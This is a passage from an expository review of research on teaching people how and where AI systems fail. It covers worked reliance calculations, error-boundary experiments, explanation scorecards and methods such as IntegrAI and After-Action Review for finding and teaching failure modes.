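Plenty of evidence shows that systems' competence is uneven. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, for example, did far worse on ordinary websites than on test posts. But the argument also depends on the errors following a pattern that users can recognise. If the analyst's classifier failed on a random 5 per cent of images, the analyst could learn nothing about its failures except how often they occur.

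The claim that users need to know how a system works is the most debatable. In the house-price experiments, seeing the model's weights didn't help people correct its worst mistakes, though it did help the researchers predict them. An analyst with hundreds of flags to review has no time to search for mistakes that way. Being told that "vehicle position matters most" wouldn't help the analyst tell correct flags from false alarms either, because it is equally true of both.

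Information about failures therefore helps users, provided they can recognise the cases it applies to and do better than the system in those cases.

### How much could users gain?

In an invented example, 90 per cent of cases are ordinary and 10 per cent are edge cases. The AI is right in 95 per cent of the ordinary cases but only 40 per cent of the edge cases, while the user, working alone, is right in 80 per cent of both. The benefit of knowing how the AI fails then depends on how well the user can tell the two kinds of case apart.

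A user who always follows the AI is right in 89.5 per cent of cases:

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5

Each time the user spots an edge case and takes over, the chance of a right answer rises from 40 to 80 per cent. Each time the user wrongly doubts the AI in an ordinary case, the chance falls from 95 to 80 per cent. If s is the share of edge cases the user spots and d is the share of ordinary cases the user wrongly doubts, then

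percentage right = 89.5 + 4s − 13.5d

A gain of 40 points in 10% of cases raises the average by 4 points, and a loss of 15 points in the other 90% lowers it by 13.5.

| What the user does | Edge cases spotted | Ordinary cases wrongly doubted | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Never follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Switches perfectly | 100% | 0% | 93.5% |
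| Spots most edge cases, with few false doubts | 60% | 10% | 90.55% |
| Spots most edge cases, with more false doubts | 60% | 20% | 89.2% |
| Doubts a fifth of everything | 20% | 20% | 87.6% |
| Knows half the edge cases precisely | 50% | 0% | 91.5% |

Perfect switching removes 4 of the 10.5 mistakes in every hundred cases. A user who spots 60 per cent of edge cases keeps some of that benefit if they wrongly doubt the AI in 10 per cent of ordinary cases. If they wrongly doubt it in more than about 18 per cent, they lose the whole benefit and would do better to follow the AI every time. Ordinary cases are nine times as common as edge cases, so even a modest rate of false doubt affects many of them.

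General scepticism does harm here. A user who is told that the AI sometimes makes mistakes, but not when, might doubt a fifth of all cases, which lowers the result to 87.6 per cent. Knowing half the edge cases precisely helps more than having a rough sense of most of them. For the analyst, "check flags on trucks parked close together at night" would be much more useful than "be careful at night".

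The example treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake in an edge case did three times as much damage as one in an ordinary case, a user who spotted 60 per cent of edge cases would do better than by always following the AI, as long as they wrongly doubted no more than 53 per cent of ordinary cases. The example also assumes that the user's own accuracy doesn't fall in edge cases. If the user, like the AI, were right in only 40 per cent of them, spotting them would bring no benefit unless someone else could help.

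### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

One objection to teaching people about failures is that they may abandon a system that performs better than they do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, using information from the students' applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and learned how accurate each one was. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, which in most of the experiments meant their own.

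People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to show users a series of errors and let them draw their own conclusions. But the participants saw individual mistakes without learning which kinds of students the model tended to misjudge. They also had to accept or reject the model as a whole, so they couldn't follow it for most students and overrule it for a few. In the worked example, they could choose only between 89.5 and 80 per cent. The experiments show that seeing errors can cause underreliance, but they don't test what happens when people learn a specific failure mode and can act on it case by case.

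Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This makes it more plausible that users can learn about a system's failures without rejecting it, if they have some way to respond.

### Which failures people can learn

Whether users can recognise a failure mode depends partly on the pattern of errors it produces. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied which patterns of error people can learn from experience. They call the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong the system's error boundary. In their notation, f(x, h(x)) is true if the system's output h(x) is the right action for the input x, and false if it isn't. The user's mental model, m(x′), is true for the cases in which the user trusts the system. The input is written x′ here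 because a person may not see the same features of a case as the system. Overreliance occurs where m is true and f is false, and underreliance where m is false and f is true.

The researchers used a game in which people inspected objects on a production line for defects, with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, the player could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The rule for which objects were defective was random, so players couldn't learn to inspect them unaided and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

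With these payments, if Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its advice makes money on average only when 4p is greater than 16(1 − p), which means when p is above 80 per cent. A player who trusted Marvin whenever it was more likely right than wrong would lose money on average when p was between 50 and 80 per cent.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 people for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Players generally came closer to the best possible choices with practice. One player's Marvin failed on every small circle. The player first learned to reject its advice on small red circles but still accepted it on small blue ones. After several more mistakes, the player worked out that colour didn't matter, and made far fewer wrong decisions after about the 45th object.

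Simple error patterns were easier to learn. Teams of a person and Marvin scored higher when the errors involved one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they involved two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell as players saw more features of each object. An analyst's images have many more features than coloured shapes, so patterns may be harder to find in practice than in the game.

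The researchers also varied how consistently Marvin failed.

| Marvin's error rate within the pattern | Error rate elsewhere | How players did |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Improved until nearly all made the best choice |
| 85% | 0% | Also improved, but learned less easily |
| 70% | 0% | Improved, but often distrusted Marvin when it was right |
| 85% | 15% | Hardly improved; about 50% made the best choice |

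The last version is probably closest to real systems, which make some mistakes almost everywhere. The payments may also have contributed to the poor result. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the pattern earned an average of 1 cent when it was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 4 cents when it was always right. Players therefore had little reason to work out where they could trust Marvin.

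An analyst would often have a harder time than the players, who learned after every decision whether it was right. If an analyst wrongly dismisses a flag and nobody looks at the image again, the analyst won't learn of the mistake. The game didn't test whether telling people the pattern of errors at the start helps. Bansal and colleagues suggest explaining error boundaries directly, and *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how a system performs on particular groups of cases.

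Some errors look random only because users can't see what causes them. Suppose the analyst's classifier fails on pictures from one type of camera, and the screen doesn't show which camera took each picture. The failures follow a clear rule, but the analyst can't predict them. Displaying the camera type would let the analyst use that rule to anticipate failures, without any change to the classifier.

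Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider a slightly less accurate model if people can learn its errors more easily. In the worked example, suppose a different model was right in 94 per cent of ordinary cases instead of 95, but its edge cases were so distinctive that the user always recognised them and never doubted an ordinary case. The user would be right in 92.6 per cent of all cases, compared with 90.55 per cent for a user who, with the original model, spots 60 per cent of edge cases and wrongly doubts 10 per cent of ordinary ones.

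*Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partly automated cars, provides some evidence from a more realistic task. It compared two interfaces and tested whether drivers understood that the automation could not handle every type of bend. Drivers using one interface scored an average of 6.24 on this question, and those using the other scored 4.30. The average across both groups also rose from 4.66 after one set of driving situations to 5.93 after a second. But the question tested only whether drivers knew that a limit existed, and to take the wheel in time they also need to recognise which bends the automation cannot handle.

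Seven years after the Marvin experiments, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people who work with AI.

### What 18 professionals said they needed

The Marvin experiments show what people can learn about a system's failures, but not whether professionals want to learn about them. For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems in fields including intelligence analysis, military command and law. They concluded that people need to know how a system "fails and misleads" as much as how it works.

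All the participants were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average and followed seven prepared questions, with follow-ups when someone mentioned a particular experience. Several of the prepared questions were about how AI systems work, but none was about failures, so when participants brought up a system's limits, the prepared questions hadn't led them to it.

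There is less evidence for the conclusion about failures than its wording suggests. The main passage on it concerns trainers, who must be able to teach users how a system fails and misleads, and how soon users might reach a grey area. Its one quotation is from a participant who worked on systems integration and AI policy. This person described edge cases as the places where a system reaches the limits of its data, and thought that how much users cared about them would depend on how quickly they came up. Elsewhere, another participant had learned early on that all the systems were brittle, without really knowing why. A third remembered companies pushing their AI at a time when nobody wanted to discuss its limitations.

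Hoffman and colleagues don't count how many participants wanted to know about failures, so "as much as" is their judgement, not a measured comparison. In their machine translation example, someone who knows that these systems tend to mistranslate idioms and colloquial phrases can anticipate errors, even without reading the original language well enough to check every sentence.

The study's guide, based on the interviews, lists what people in different roles want explained. Trainers want a large collection of edge cases and want to help users notice when a situation is approaching one. Policymakers want demonstrations that include edge cases. The entry for end users includes help with troubleshooting and displays that show when the data might be inadequate, but it doesn't mention edge cases. The discussion suggests that end users may need to understand them too. Only four participants described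 themselves as end users, and none had that as their main current role. The study is therefore better evidence about people who train users, buy systems or set policy than about people in the analyst's position.

The participants disagreed about how much they needed to know about a system's workings. The article lists four who said they didn't care or didn't need to know how it works, and only three who explicitly said they wanted an explanation. Yet eleven thought that they or others sometimes needed to go into technical detail. Their jobs probably account for some of the difference. One participant, who had to explain results to a commander, disliked using tools that couldn't be explained. This person would change one input at a time to see what happened and compare the tool's answer with a separate analysis, which are also good ways to find failures.

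More of them asked about data. At least eleven wanted to know what data a system used, or to see how its output changed with different inputs. They asked whether the training data were biased and whether the data matched the situation in which people would use the system.

Hoffman and colleagues found that adopters who trusted a vendor could feel less need to explore the system themselves, while distrust of the vendor could outweigh their own view of the system's reliability. One participant complained that contractors "promise us the world" and that some of their tools did nothing useful. Relying on a good engineer's opinion makes sense when an analyst can't inspect the classifier. But if a trusted vendor doesn't mention an important failure mode, the analyst may have no reason to look for it.

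The study interviewed only 18 people, 16 of them men, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts. They also acknowledge that they identified the themes by subjective judgement. More importantly, interviews reveal what people think would help them, which may differ from what improves their decisions. As support, the study cites a focus group of 12 professionals run by Sam Hepenstal and David McNeish, in which developers and users worked through scenarios involving AI and said that, among other needs, they needed to understand its limitations.

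### The competence envelope

Mueller and Klein, two members of the interview team, had argued for more than a decade that users should be taught how tools fail. Their *Improving Users' Mental Models of Intelligent Software Tools* (2011) proposed tutorials that let people experience both a tool's successes and its failures, to help them understand its competence envelope, especially the boundary conditions at which its performance breaks down.

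The conditions in which a system works reliably may differ from the developer's stated limits. An image classifier, for example, might work well on some images outside its intended use and badly on some within it.

The envelope also usually lacks a sharp edge. As daylight fades, the classifier's accuracy might drop from 95 per cent in the afternoon to 85 at dusk and 60 at night. The analyst should stop relying on it when its accuracy falls below their own. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone should still follow the classifier at dusk, but someone who is right 90 per cent of the time should not. Two users of the same system may therefore need to stop relying on it at different points, even if they agree about how it performs.

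### A scorecard for explanations

DARPA's psychology team also proposed a scorecard for checking whether a system gives users the information they need to work out its limits themselves. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021) present it in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* as a tool for comparing what different systems offer. It is based on self-explanation, the effort people make to understand a system from whatever information they have. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* lists the scorecard's eight levels. The examples in the table apply them to the analyst's classifier.

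| Level | What the user receives | Example for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation | A flag with no reason |
| 2. Features | Signs of what the AI analysed | A heat map over the trucks |
| 3. Successes | Cases the AI got right | Ten correct flags |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general account of how it works | A description of the network and the threshold |
| 5. AI reasoning | The rules or weights behind its choices | The weight the classifier gives to open doors |
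| 6. Failures | Cases the AI got wrong | Five false alarms, each showing parked trucks |
| 7. Comparisons | Contrasts between cases | Two similar scenes, one flagged and one not |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | Reasons for the errors | The classifier treats closeness as a sign of loading |

The levels are ordered by the complexity of the reasoning they support. The team expects higher levels to be more useful in general but doesn't claim they always are. An experienced analyst might learn more from ten well-chosen successes than from a confused diagnosis. Combining levels also helps. For example, a heat map is more informative when the analyst can compare maps from correct flags and false alarms.

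Users who see a system's successes before its failures may form the wrong idea of how it works. Ten correct flags may give the analyst a clear idea of what the classifier recognises, but they are compatible with several rules. The classifier might look for crates moving between trucks, or it might only measure how far apart the trucks are. Five false alarms with no crates in sight rule out the first possibility. A user who already knows roughly what the system does can therefore learn more from a few failures than from many additional successes.

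In *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) used a later, seven-level version of the scorecard to review recent research. They found that many systems still offered low-level explanations, such as lists of features or highlighted images. Users may instead want to know what the system can get wrong. The scorecard records what information a system provides, so a high score doesn't establish that users make better decisions with the system.

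### Explaining why a system errs

Diagnosis of failures is at the top of the scorecard because it lets users predict errors they haven't seen. If the analyst learns that the classifier treats closeness as a sign of loading, they have reason to check flags on traffic jams and crowded car parks, even if the developer has never mentioned those cases.

But explaining an error can also make users more forgiving of it. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed this in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). University students used an automated aid to help them decide whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they expected the aid to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even an aid that performed well, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation restored some trust and reliance, even when the aid's performance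 didn't justify them.

So the same explanation could correct underreliance on a good aid and cause overreliance on a bad one. This strongly challenges the assumption that any information about failures makes trust more appropriate. The explanation made the errors understandable, but knowing why an aid errs doesn't necessarily tell people how often it errs or which photographs to check. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, much of the added trust was unwarranted, because people would have heard the same explanation whether the aid was good or bad.

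The explanation "the classifier sometimes confuses parked trucks with loading because the two look alike" might have the same effect on the analyst. It sounds reasonable, and might reassure the analyst that the developer has the problem under control. A more useful description would include how to recognise the problem, how common it is and what to do about it, such as "At night, 40 per cent of flags on trucks parked side by side are false. Look for open doors or people before you pursue one." An analyst who sees the figure is less likely to excuse a serious weakness, and can follow the instruction to act on the warning without rejecting every night-time flag.

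### Workarounds and confusions

The need for a practical response also came up in research with people who control chemical plants. Joseph Borders, Gary Klein and Ron Besuijen studied eight petrochemical panel operators, who monitor and adjust complicated equipment from a control room. Klein had previously thought of a mental model as someone's understanding of how something works. According to ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, the operators' accounts led the team to a definition with four parts:

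- how the system works;
- how it fails;
- workarounds;
- confusions.

A workaround helps users decide what to do when they know a system may be wrong. If the analyst knows that parked trucks cause false alarms at night, the workaround may be to compare two pictures taken ten minutes apart, since crates will have moved if anyone is loading. Without a workaround, the analyst might know that a flag is doubtful but still have to guess whether it is correct.

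In Farnam Street's interview *Gary Klein*, Klein describes the fourth part as anticipating confusion among the people one works with. An analyst might understand that a flag only marks an image for review, while a colleague on the next shift takes it as confirmation. The colleague would then make a mistake even though the classifier worked as intended. Developers who test only the classifier would miss this problem, because it arises when one person passes the output to another.

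The matrix usefully extends the idea that users need to know about failures, but its evidence comes from eight people in one industry. The operators also had long experience of particular plants. Someone who uses an AI system for an hour a week may never see enough failures to discover workarounds, and would have to learn them from other users or a trainer.

### Incomplete and outdated lists

No list of failures can be complete, because developers can describe only the failures they have found or anticipated, and users will eventually meet others. A partial list can still be valuable. In the worked example, knowing half the edge cases precisely raised the share of right answers from 89.5 to 91.5 per cent, even though the user missed the other half.

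A partial list of failure modes could do harm if users treated everything outside it as safe. Suppose that general care already lets a user spot 40 per cent of edge cases but also leads them to wrongly doubt 5 per cent of ordinary ones. That user is right in about 90.4 per cent of cases. If the user then received a list covering only 20 per cent of edge cases and stopped looking for others, the figure would be 90.3 per cent. The list would be accurate and easy to apply, but it wouldn't make the user right more often. A developer can reduce this risk by stating which conditions it tested and which it didn't.

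Updates can also make what users have learned about a system's failures out of date. In earlier experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that replacing an AI with a more accurate version could make people's results worse if the new version failed in cases where they had learned to trust the old one. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right.

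Suppose the analyst's old classifier was right on 90 of 100 test images. An update gets 93 right, but fails on 5 of the 90 that the old version handled correctly, so its compatibility is 85 ÷ 90, or about 94 per cent. The developer could truthfully announce an improvement from 90 to 93 per cent, but the analyst would have no reason to check the 5 new failures, because the classifier used to be reliable on those images. An update notice should therefore identify the kinds of image on which the new version does worse.

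## Edge cases: how they are found and taught to users

Someone has to find the images on which an updated classifier fails before anyone can warn the analyst about them. Browsing through mistakes is slow, because edge cases are rare and each one can look like an isolated accident. Testers have developed better methods. Users must then remember what the testers found and recognise similar cases, which many participants in experiments failed to do.

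### Testing both sides of a boundary

Software testers have long looked for faults at boundaries, where a small change in the input makes a program behave differently. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks email addresses. It accepts an address with one dot between two letters but rejects the same address with two dots. The two addresses form a boundary pair.

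Search programs can find such pairs automatically by looking for inputs that are close together but produce very different outputs. One measure they use is

program derivative = difference between outputs ÷ difference between inputs

Suppose the classifier's score for loading falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the gap between two trucks grows from 3 metres to 3.5. The program derivative is 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4 per metre. If widening the gap from 8 metres to 8.5 lowers the score only from 0.10 to 0.08, the derivative is 0.04 per metre, so the search would report the first pair. A single sharp boundary can produce hundreds of nearly identical pairs. For three of their four test functions, Akbarova and colleagues therefore took the 100 highest-scoring pairs, picked the ten that differed most from one another and chose five of those to show people.

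A boundary pair doesn't show which output is wrong, if either is. Every classifier has to stop flagging trucks at some distance, and someone who knows about loading must judge whether that distance is right. The method also needs a sensible measure of how far apart two inputs are. This is fairly easy to define for dates or body weights, which were among the inputs in this study, but harder for photographs, because two of them can differ in millions of pixels and still show the same scene.

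### Changing an agent's situation

Charles River Analytics, a company in the DARPA programme, came across a serious weakness while changing inputs in this way to produce explanations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent the team trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent consistently finished all or most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. But when the team tried to explain a move by changing the scene, for example by removing an enemy, and checking whether the agent would have acted differently, the results made no sense.

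After a lot of debugging, the team began to suspect the agent instead of the explanation software. They removed enemies, moved the player, and marked parts of the board as already visited, as happens in normal play. The agent's score fell sharply each time, even though the board with visited parts was no harder than the original. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for others. Someone who had watched it play well would have had no reason to expect this.

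More varied training helped. The team trained agents on up to 10,000 variants of CoinRun, a game designed to offer many different levels. An agent trained with the PPO2 algorithm then coped with 90 per cent of new variants, and one trained with DQN, the algorithm behind the Amidar agent, coped with 80 per cent. An operator deciding whether to delegate a mission should therefore ask how varied the agent's training was, as well as how well it scored.

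### Searching for groups of errors

For a classifier that has already processed thousands of test cases, developers can search the results for groups with many errors. Not every group is worth teaching. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, judge groups by two measures:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct outputs in the group

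Suppose the analyst's classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 test images. Sixty images show trucks parked close together at night, and the classifier gets 24 of those wrong. This group covers 24 per cent of the errors, and its error ratio is 24 errors to 36 correct outputs, or 0.67. A broader group, "night-time images", would cover more of the errors but might include so many correct outputs that a warning would do more harm than good. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or at least one error in every three cases, but suggest a lower threshold where mistakes are dangerous.

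On school mathematics problems that people had already labelled by skill, GPT-3.5 had five such groups above the threshold, covering 37.6 per cent of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, covering 11.2 per cent. A user of GPT-4o would have fewer groups to learn, but would still not anticipate most of its errors.

Developers often have no such labels. IntegrAI, a method that Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested on road photographs among other data, finds and describes groups without them:

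1. People do the task alone and with the AI. The researchers record who was right about each image and when people used the AI's answer.
2. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists.
3. The program searches for a region, defined by a central point and a radius, in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. It can stretch the region so that some features count more than others.
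4. It rejects regions that are too small or too large, that mix cases where people should use the AI with cases where they shouldn't, or that would prevent too few mistakes.
5. It adds the best region to its list, assumes that people now act correctly there, and searches for another.
6. A language model reads captions from inside and outside the region and writes a description. The program then finds an outside image that fits the description well and an inside image that fits it badly, and the language model revises its text. This step can repeat several times.

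In one example, the first description mentioned highways at night in various kinds of weather. It omitted that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The program then found a busy city street that resembled the description, and the language model revised the description. A further round produced a description of clear, uncongested highways at night.

The fourth step depends on the gain from teaching a rule:

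gain = mistakes people make now − mistakes they would make if they followed the rule

An analyst who follows all 40 of a classifier's flags in a region, 16 of them false, makes 16 mistakes. If the analyst would make only 7 working alone, teaching them to ignore the classifier there prevents 9 mistakes. If they already ignore it there, the teaching prevents none, however bad the classifier is. IntegrAI therefore looks for mistakes in users' mental models as well as in the AI.

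IntegrAI's regions can be useful without being accurate. On the road photographs, a simulated user who followed its rules erred on 17.8 per cent of test images, compared with about 19 per cent for rival methods. The researchers also planted regions in simulated data and checked whether IntegrAI recovered them. On a scale where 0 is chance-level and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 for road photographs, 0.07 for a second set of images and 0.17 for exam questions.

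Stringham and colleagues found a similar weakness in the descriptions. They scored how well several methods' descriptions matched known failure patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). IntegrAI never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages between 2.86 and 4.47. The test didn't penalise methods for inventing false patterns, so a developer would still need to check each description against new cases.

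### Reviewing an agent's decisions

People who know the subject can also find flaws themselves. Researchers at Oregon State University, another team in the DARPA programme, first tried giving them better explanations. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues) describes a study in which 124 people predicted an agent's next move at 14 points in a game. Their success varied greatly between situations, and there was no evidence that they improved. The team came to think that users had to invent a procedure for studying the agent as well as trying to understand it.

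After-Action Review for AI adapts the reviews that the US Army uses to discuss what happened in an exercise and why. A facilitator defines the domain and explains the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen. The person assessing the agent then identifies what did happen, describes why, and records what they learned. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

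Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the review procedure with 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. Thirty-three followed the procedure and 32 did not. Everyone watched an agent lose a game based on StarCraft II and saw the same diagrams of the future moves it had considered. The diagrams contained ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two units of a type in the next round, although the opponent had a single building that could produce only one per round. Knowing the rules was enough to spot this flaw.

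| Average result | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall: share of the ten flaws found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision: share of reports that identified a flaw | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. People who report more problems usually report more false ones too, so it is encouraging that precision rose along with recall. Khanna and colleagues write that reviewers were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the reviewers' recall was about three times as high.

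Even so, the reviewers missed more than three-quarters of the flaws, and most of their reports were mistaken or repeated an earlier one. The task was also easier than real use in some ways. The researchers had exaggerated some of the flaws because people in pilot tests rarely noticed them, and showed only the parts of the agent's reasoning that contained them. The reviewers also spent significantly longer on the task, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. The analyst could use such a review to supplement automatic searches, and several people reviewing the same decisions would probably find more flaws than one person would.

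### Teaching with examples and rules

Once testers know where a system fails, they can teach users before the users start work. In Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag's *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people learned from a small set of selected examples. The selection method assumes that someone who meets a new case recalls similar examples and does what worked in those cases, or falls back on habit if none come to mind. The program picks examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that would prevent the most mistakes by such a person.

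Participants in the study answered questions about passages of text with help from a simulated AI whose weak areas the researchers knew. After each example, they found out whether they and the AI were right, saw what similar cases had in common, and wrote down a lesson in their own words. Only about half worked out where the AI failed. Those who did performed better afterwards, but they may have been more careful or capable to begin with.

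IntegrAI teaches the rule explicitly. After trying an example, the learner reads a description of the region it comes from, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI there, and accuracy figures for both people and the AI. The learner can also browse other examples from the region, and repeats any lesson they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested these lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, with 50 participants in each condition. In the other, they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants took the lessons and also saw the relevant recommendation beside each new case, while others saw the recommendations without the lessons.

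| Condition | Traffic lights: accuracy | Exam questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, with recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons significantly improved accuracy on the traffic light task compared with using the AI without lessons. Simpler lessons, which used another method's regions and left out the descriptions, raised accuracy to 80.4 per cent, but that gain was not significant. On the exam questions, lessons had no effect, and recommendations alone may have done harm.

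The contrast may be due to how accurate people were compared with the AI. On the traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so switching between them at the right times could help. On the exam questions, people alone scored 20 points lower than GPT-3.5, and knowing that it was probably wrong didn't give them the right answer. The model's short explanations also sometimes included expressions of uncertainty, which may already have helped people notice some of its errors.

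### Short descriptions of failures

Developers can instead show a warning when it applies. For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 225 people to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. A third worked alone, a third had an AI that they understood to be 90 per cent accurate, and a third had the same AI with descriptions of its behaviour. Each person labelled 30 items, including ten from two types on which the AI did much worse than usual. The descriptions appeared with those ten items and briefly stated the AI's accuracy on that type.

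Descriptions could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on items that came with a warning, and they tended to rely on the AI more for items that didn't. But a warning adds little if the AI's mistake is already obvious, and it can't help people who don't know the right answer.

The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the improvement. The screen also showed participants when a warning applied, which spared them the hardest part of using one. A developer can show the analyst when a warning applies if software can detect the relevant condition, such as the camera type or time of day. But detecting that two trucks are parked and not loading would require the same judgement that the classifier gets wrong.

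Akbarova and colleagues asked 27 software professionals to rate explanations, written by GPT-4.1 in at most 150 characters each, of 20 boundary pairs. About 64 per cent of the ratings were positive and 17 per cent negative. Participants preferred clearly structured explanations, and some suggested describing the valid case first and then what makes the other one invalid. Participants also wanted definitions of technical terms, links to authoritative standards, and more examples close to the boundary. Beginners and experts needed different amounts of detail.

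One obviously wrong explanation described a date function as changing the year from three digits to four between the years 199 and 200, although the outputs on the screen were "0199" and "0200". Readers gave it a median of 2 out of 5 for usefulness but 3 for correctness, so some readers did not reject it even with the contradicting outputs beside it. The study measured opinions of explanations for simple functions, not whether the explanations helped anyone avoid a mistake.

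### When first impressions persist

Users may already hold beliefs about AI that a good explanation doesn't change. Druce and colleagues deliberately built failures into an agent that could control some of a player's soldiers in StarCraft II, then paired it with people who had played the game for 50 to 100 hours. The failures occurred in about a third of the attack waves. For example, one version of the agent stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

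Some participants saw a few failures and dismissed the agent as terrible. Others understood the correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail for such a reason. Many described the agent as scared or overwhelmed, as if it were a person. To correct these ideas, the team showed contrasting examples of good and bad performance and had people read explanations aloud and reflect on them.

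After this training, participants understood the agent better and did better at the game. They chose more wisely when to use it, and often moved their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the area that triggered a failure. They could devise this workaround only because they knew the exact condition. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations, although people who saw explanations had also had more practice by then.

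### Predicting where language models fail

This problem is harder with general-purpose language models, because people tend to judge them as they would judge a person. Someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that a person who understood it would find easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in wording or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a model with a good average may still be difficult to use well.

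*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on tasks that economists use to make experimental participants work. The models averaged 100 per cent on addition but only 27.2 per cent on counting zeros, which is less demanding for people. The averages combine models of different ages, so the newest may do much better. On some social-reasoning tasks in *CogToM* (2026), human experts agreed on more than 90 per cent of the answers, while models' average accuracy was between 30 and 80 per cent.

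What people find difficult is still a partial guide to where a model will fail. On most tasks in *CogToM*, model accuracy closely matched expert agreement. *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025) also found that models' accuracy generally fell as questions became harder for people, though with many exceptions. Failures on easy questions are dangerous because users see no reason to check the answers. Asking the model whether it will succeed only partly helps. Every model tested in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) was overconfident about coding tasks, although most were better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve.

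Stringham and colleagues tested whether teaching helps people predict these failures. Twenty people looked at 20 exam questions and decided whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, produced by IntegrAI, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen people improved. This suggests that IntegrAI's lessons in the earlier exam study may have taught people something that their accuracy didn't reveal, because a person can correctly decide not to trust an answer and still be unable to find a better one.

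The results varied enormously by subject.

| Type of question | Correct predictions before teaching | Correct predictions after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions outside the taught failure patterns | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where predictions got worse, people seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. The figures for single subjects are rough, since each person judged only 20 questions. The study also had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without being taught, and its participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. People without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it, which is a hopeful sign for ordinary users.

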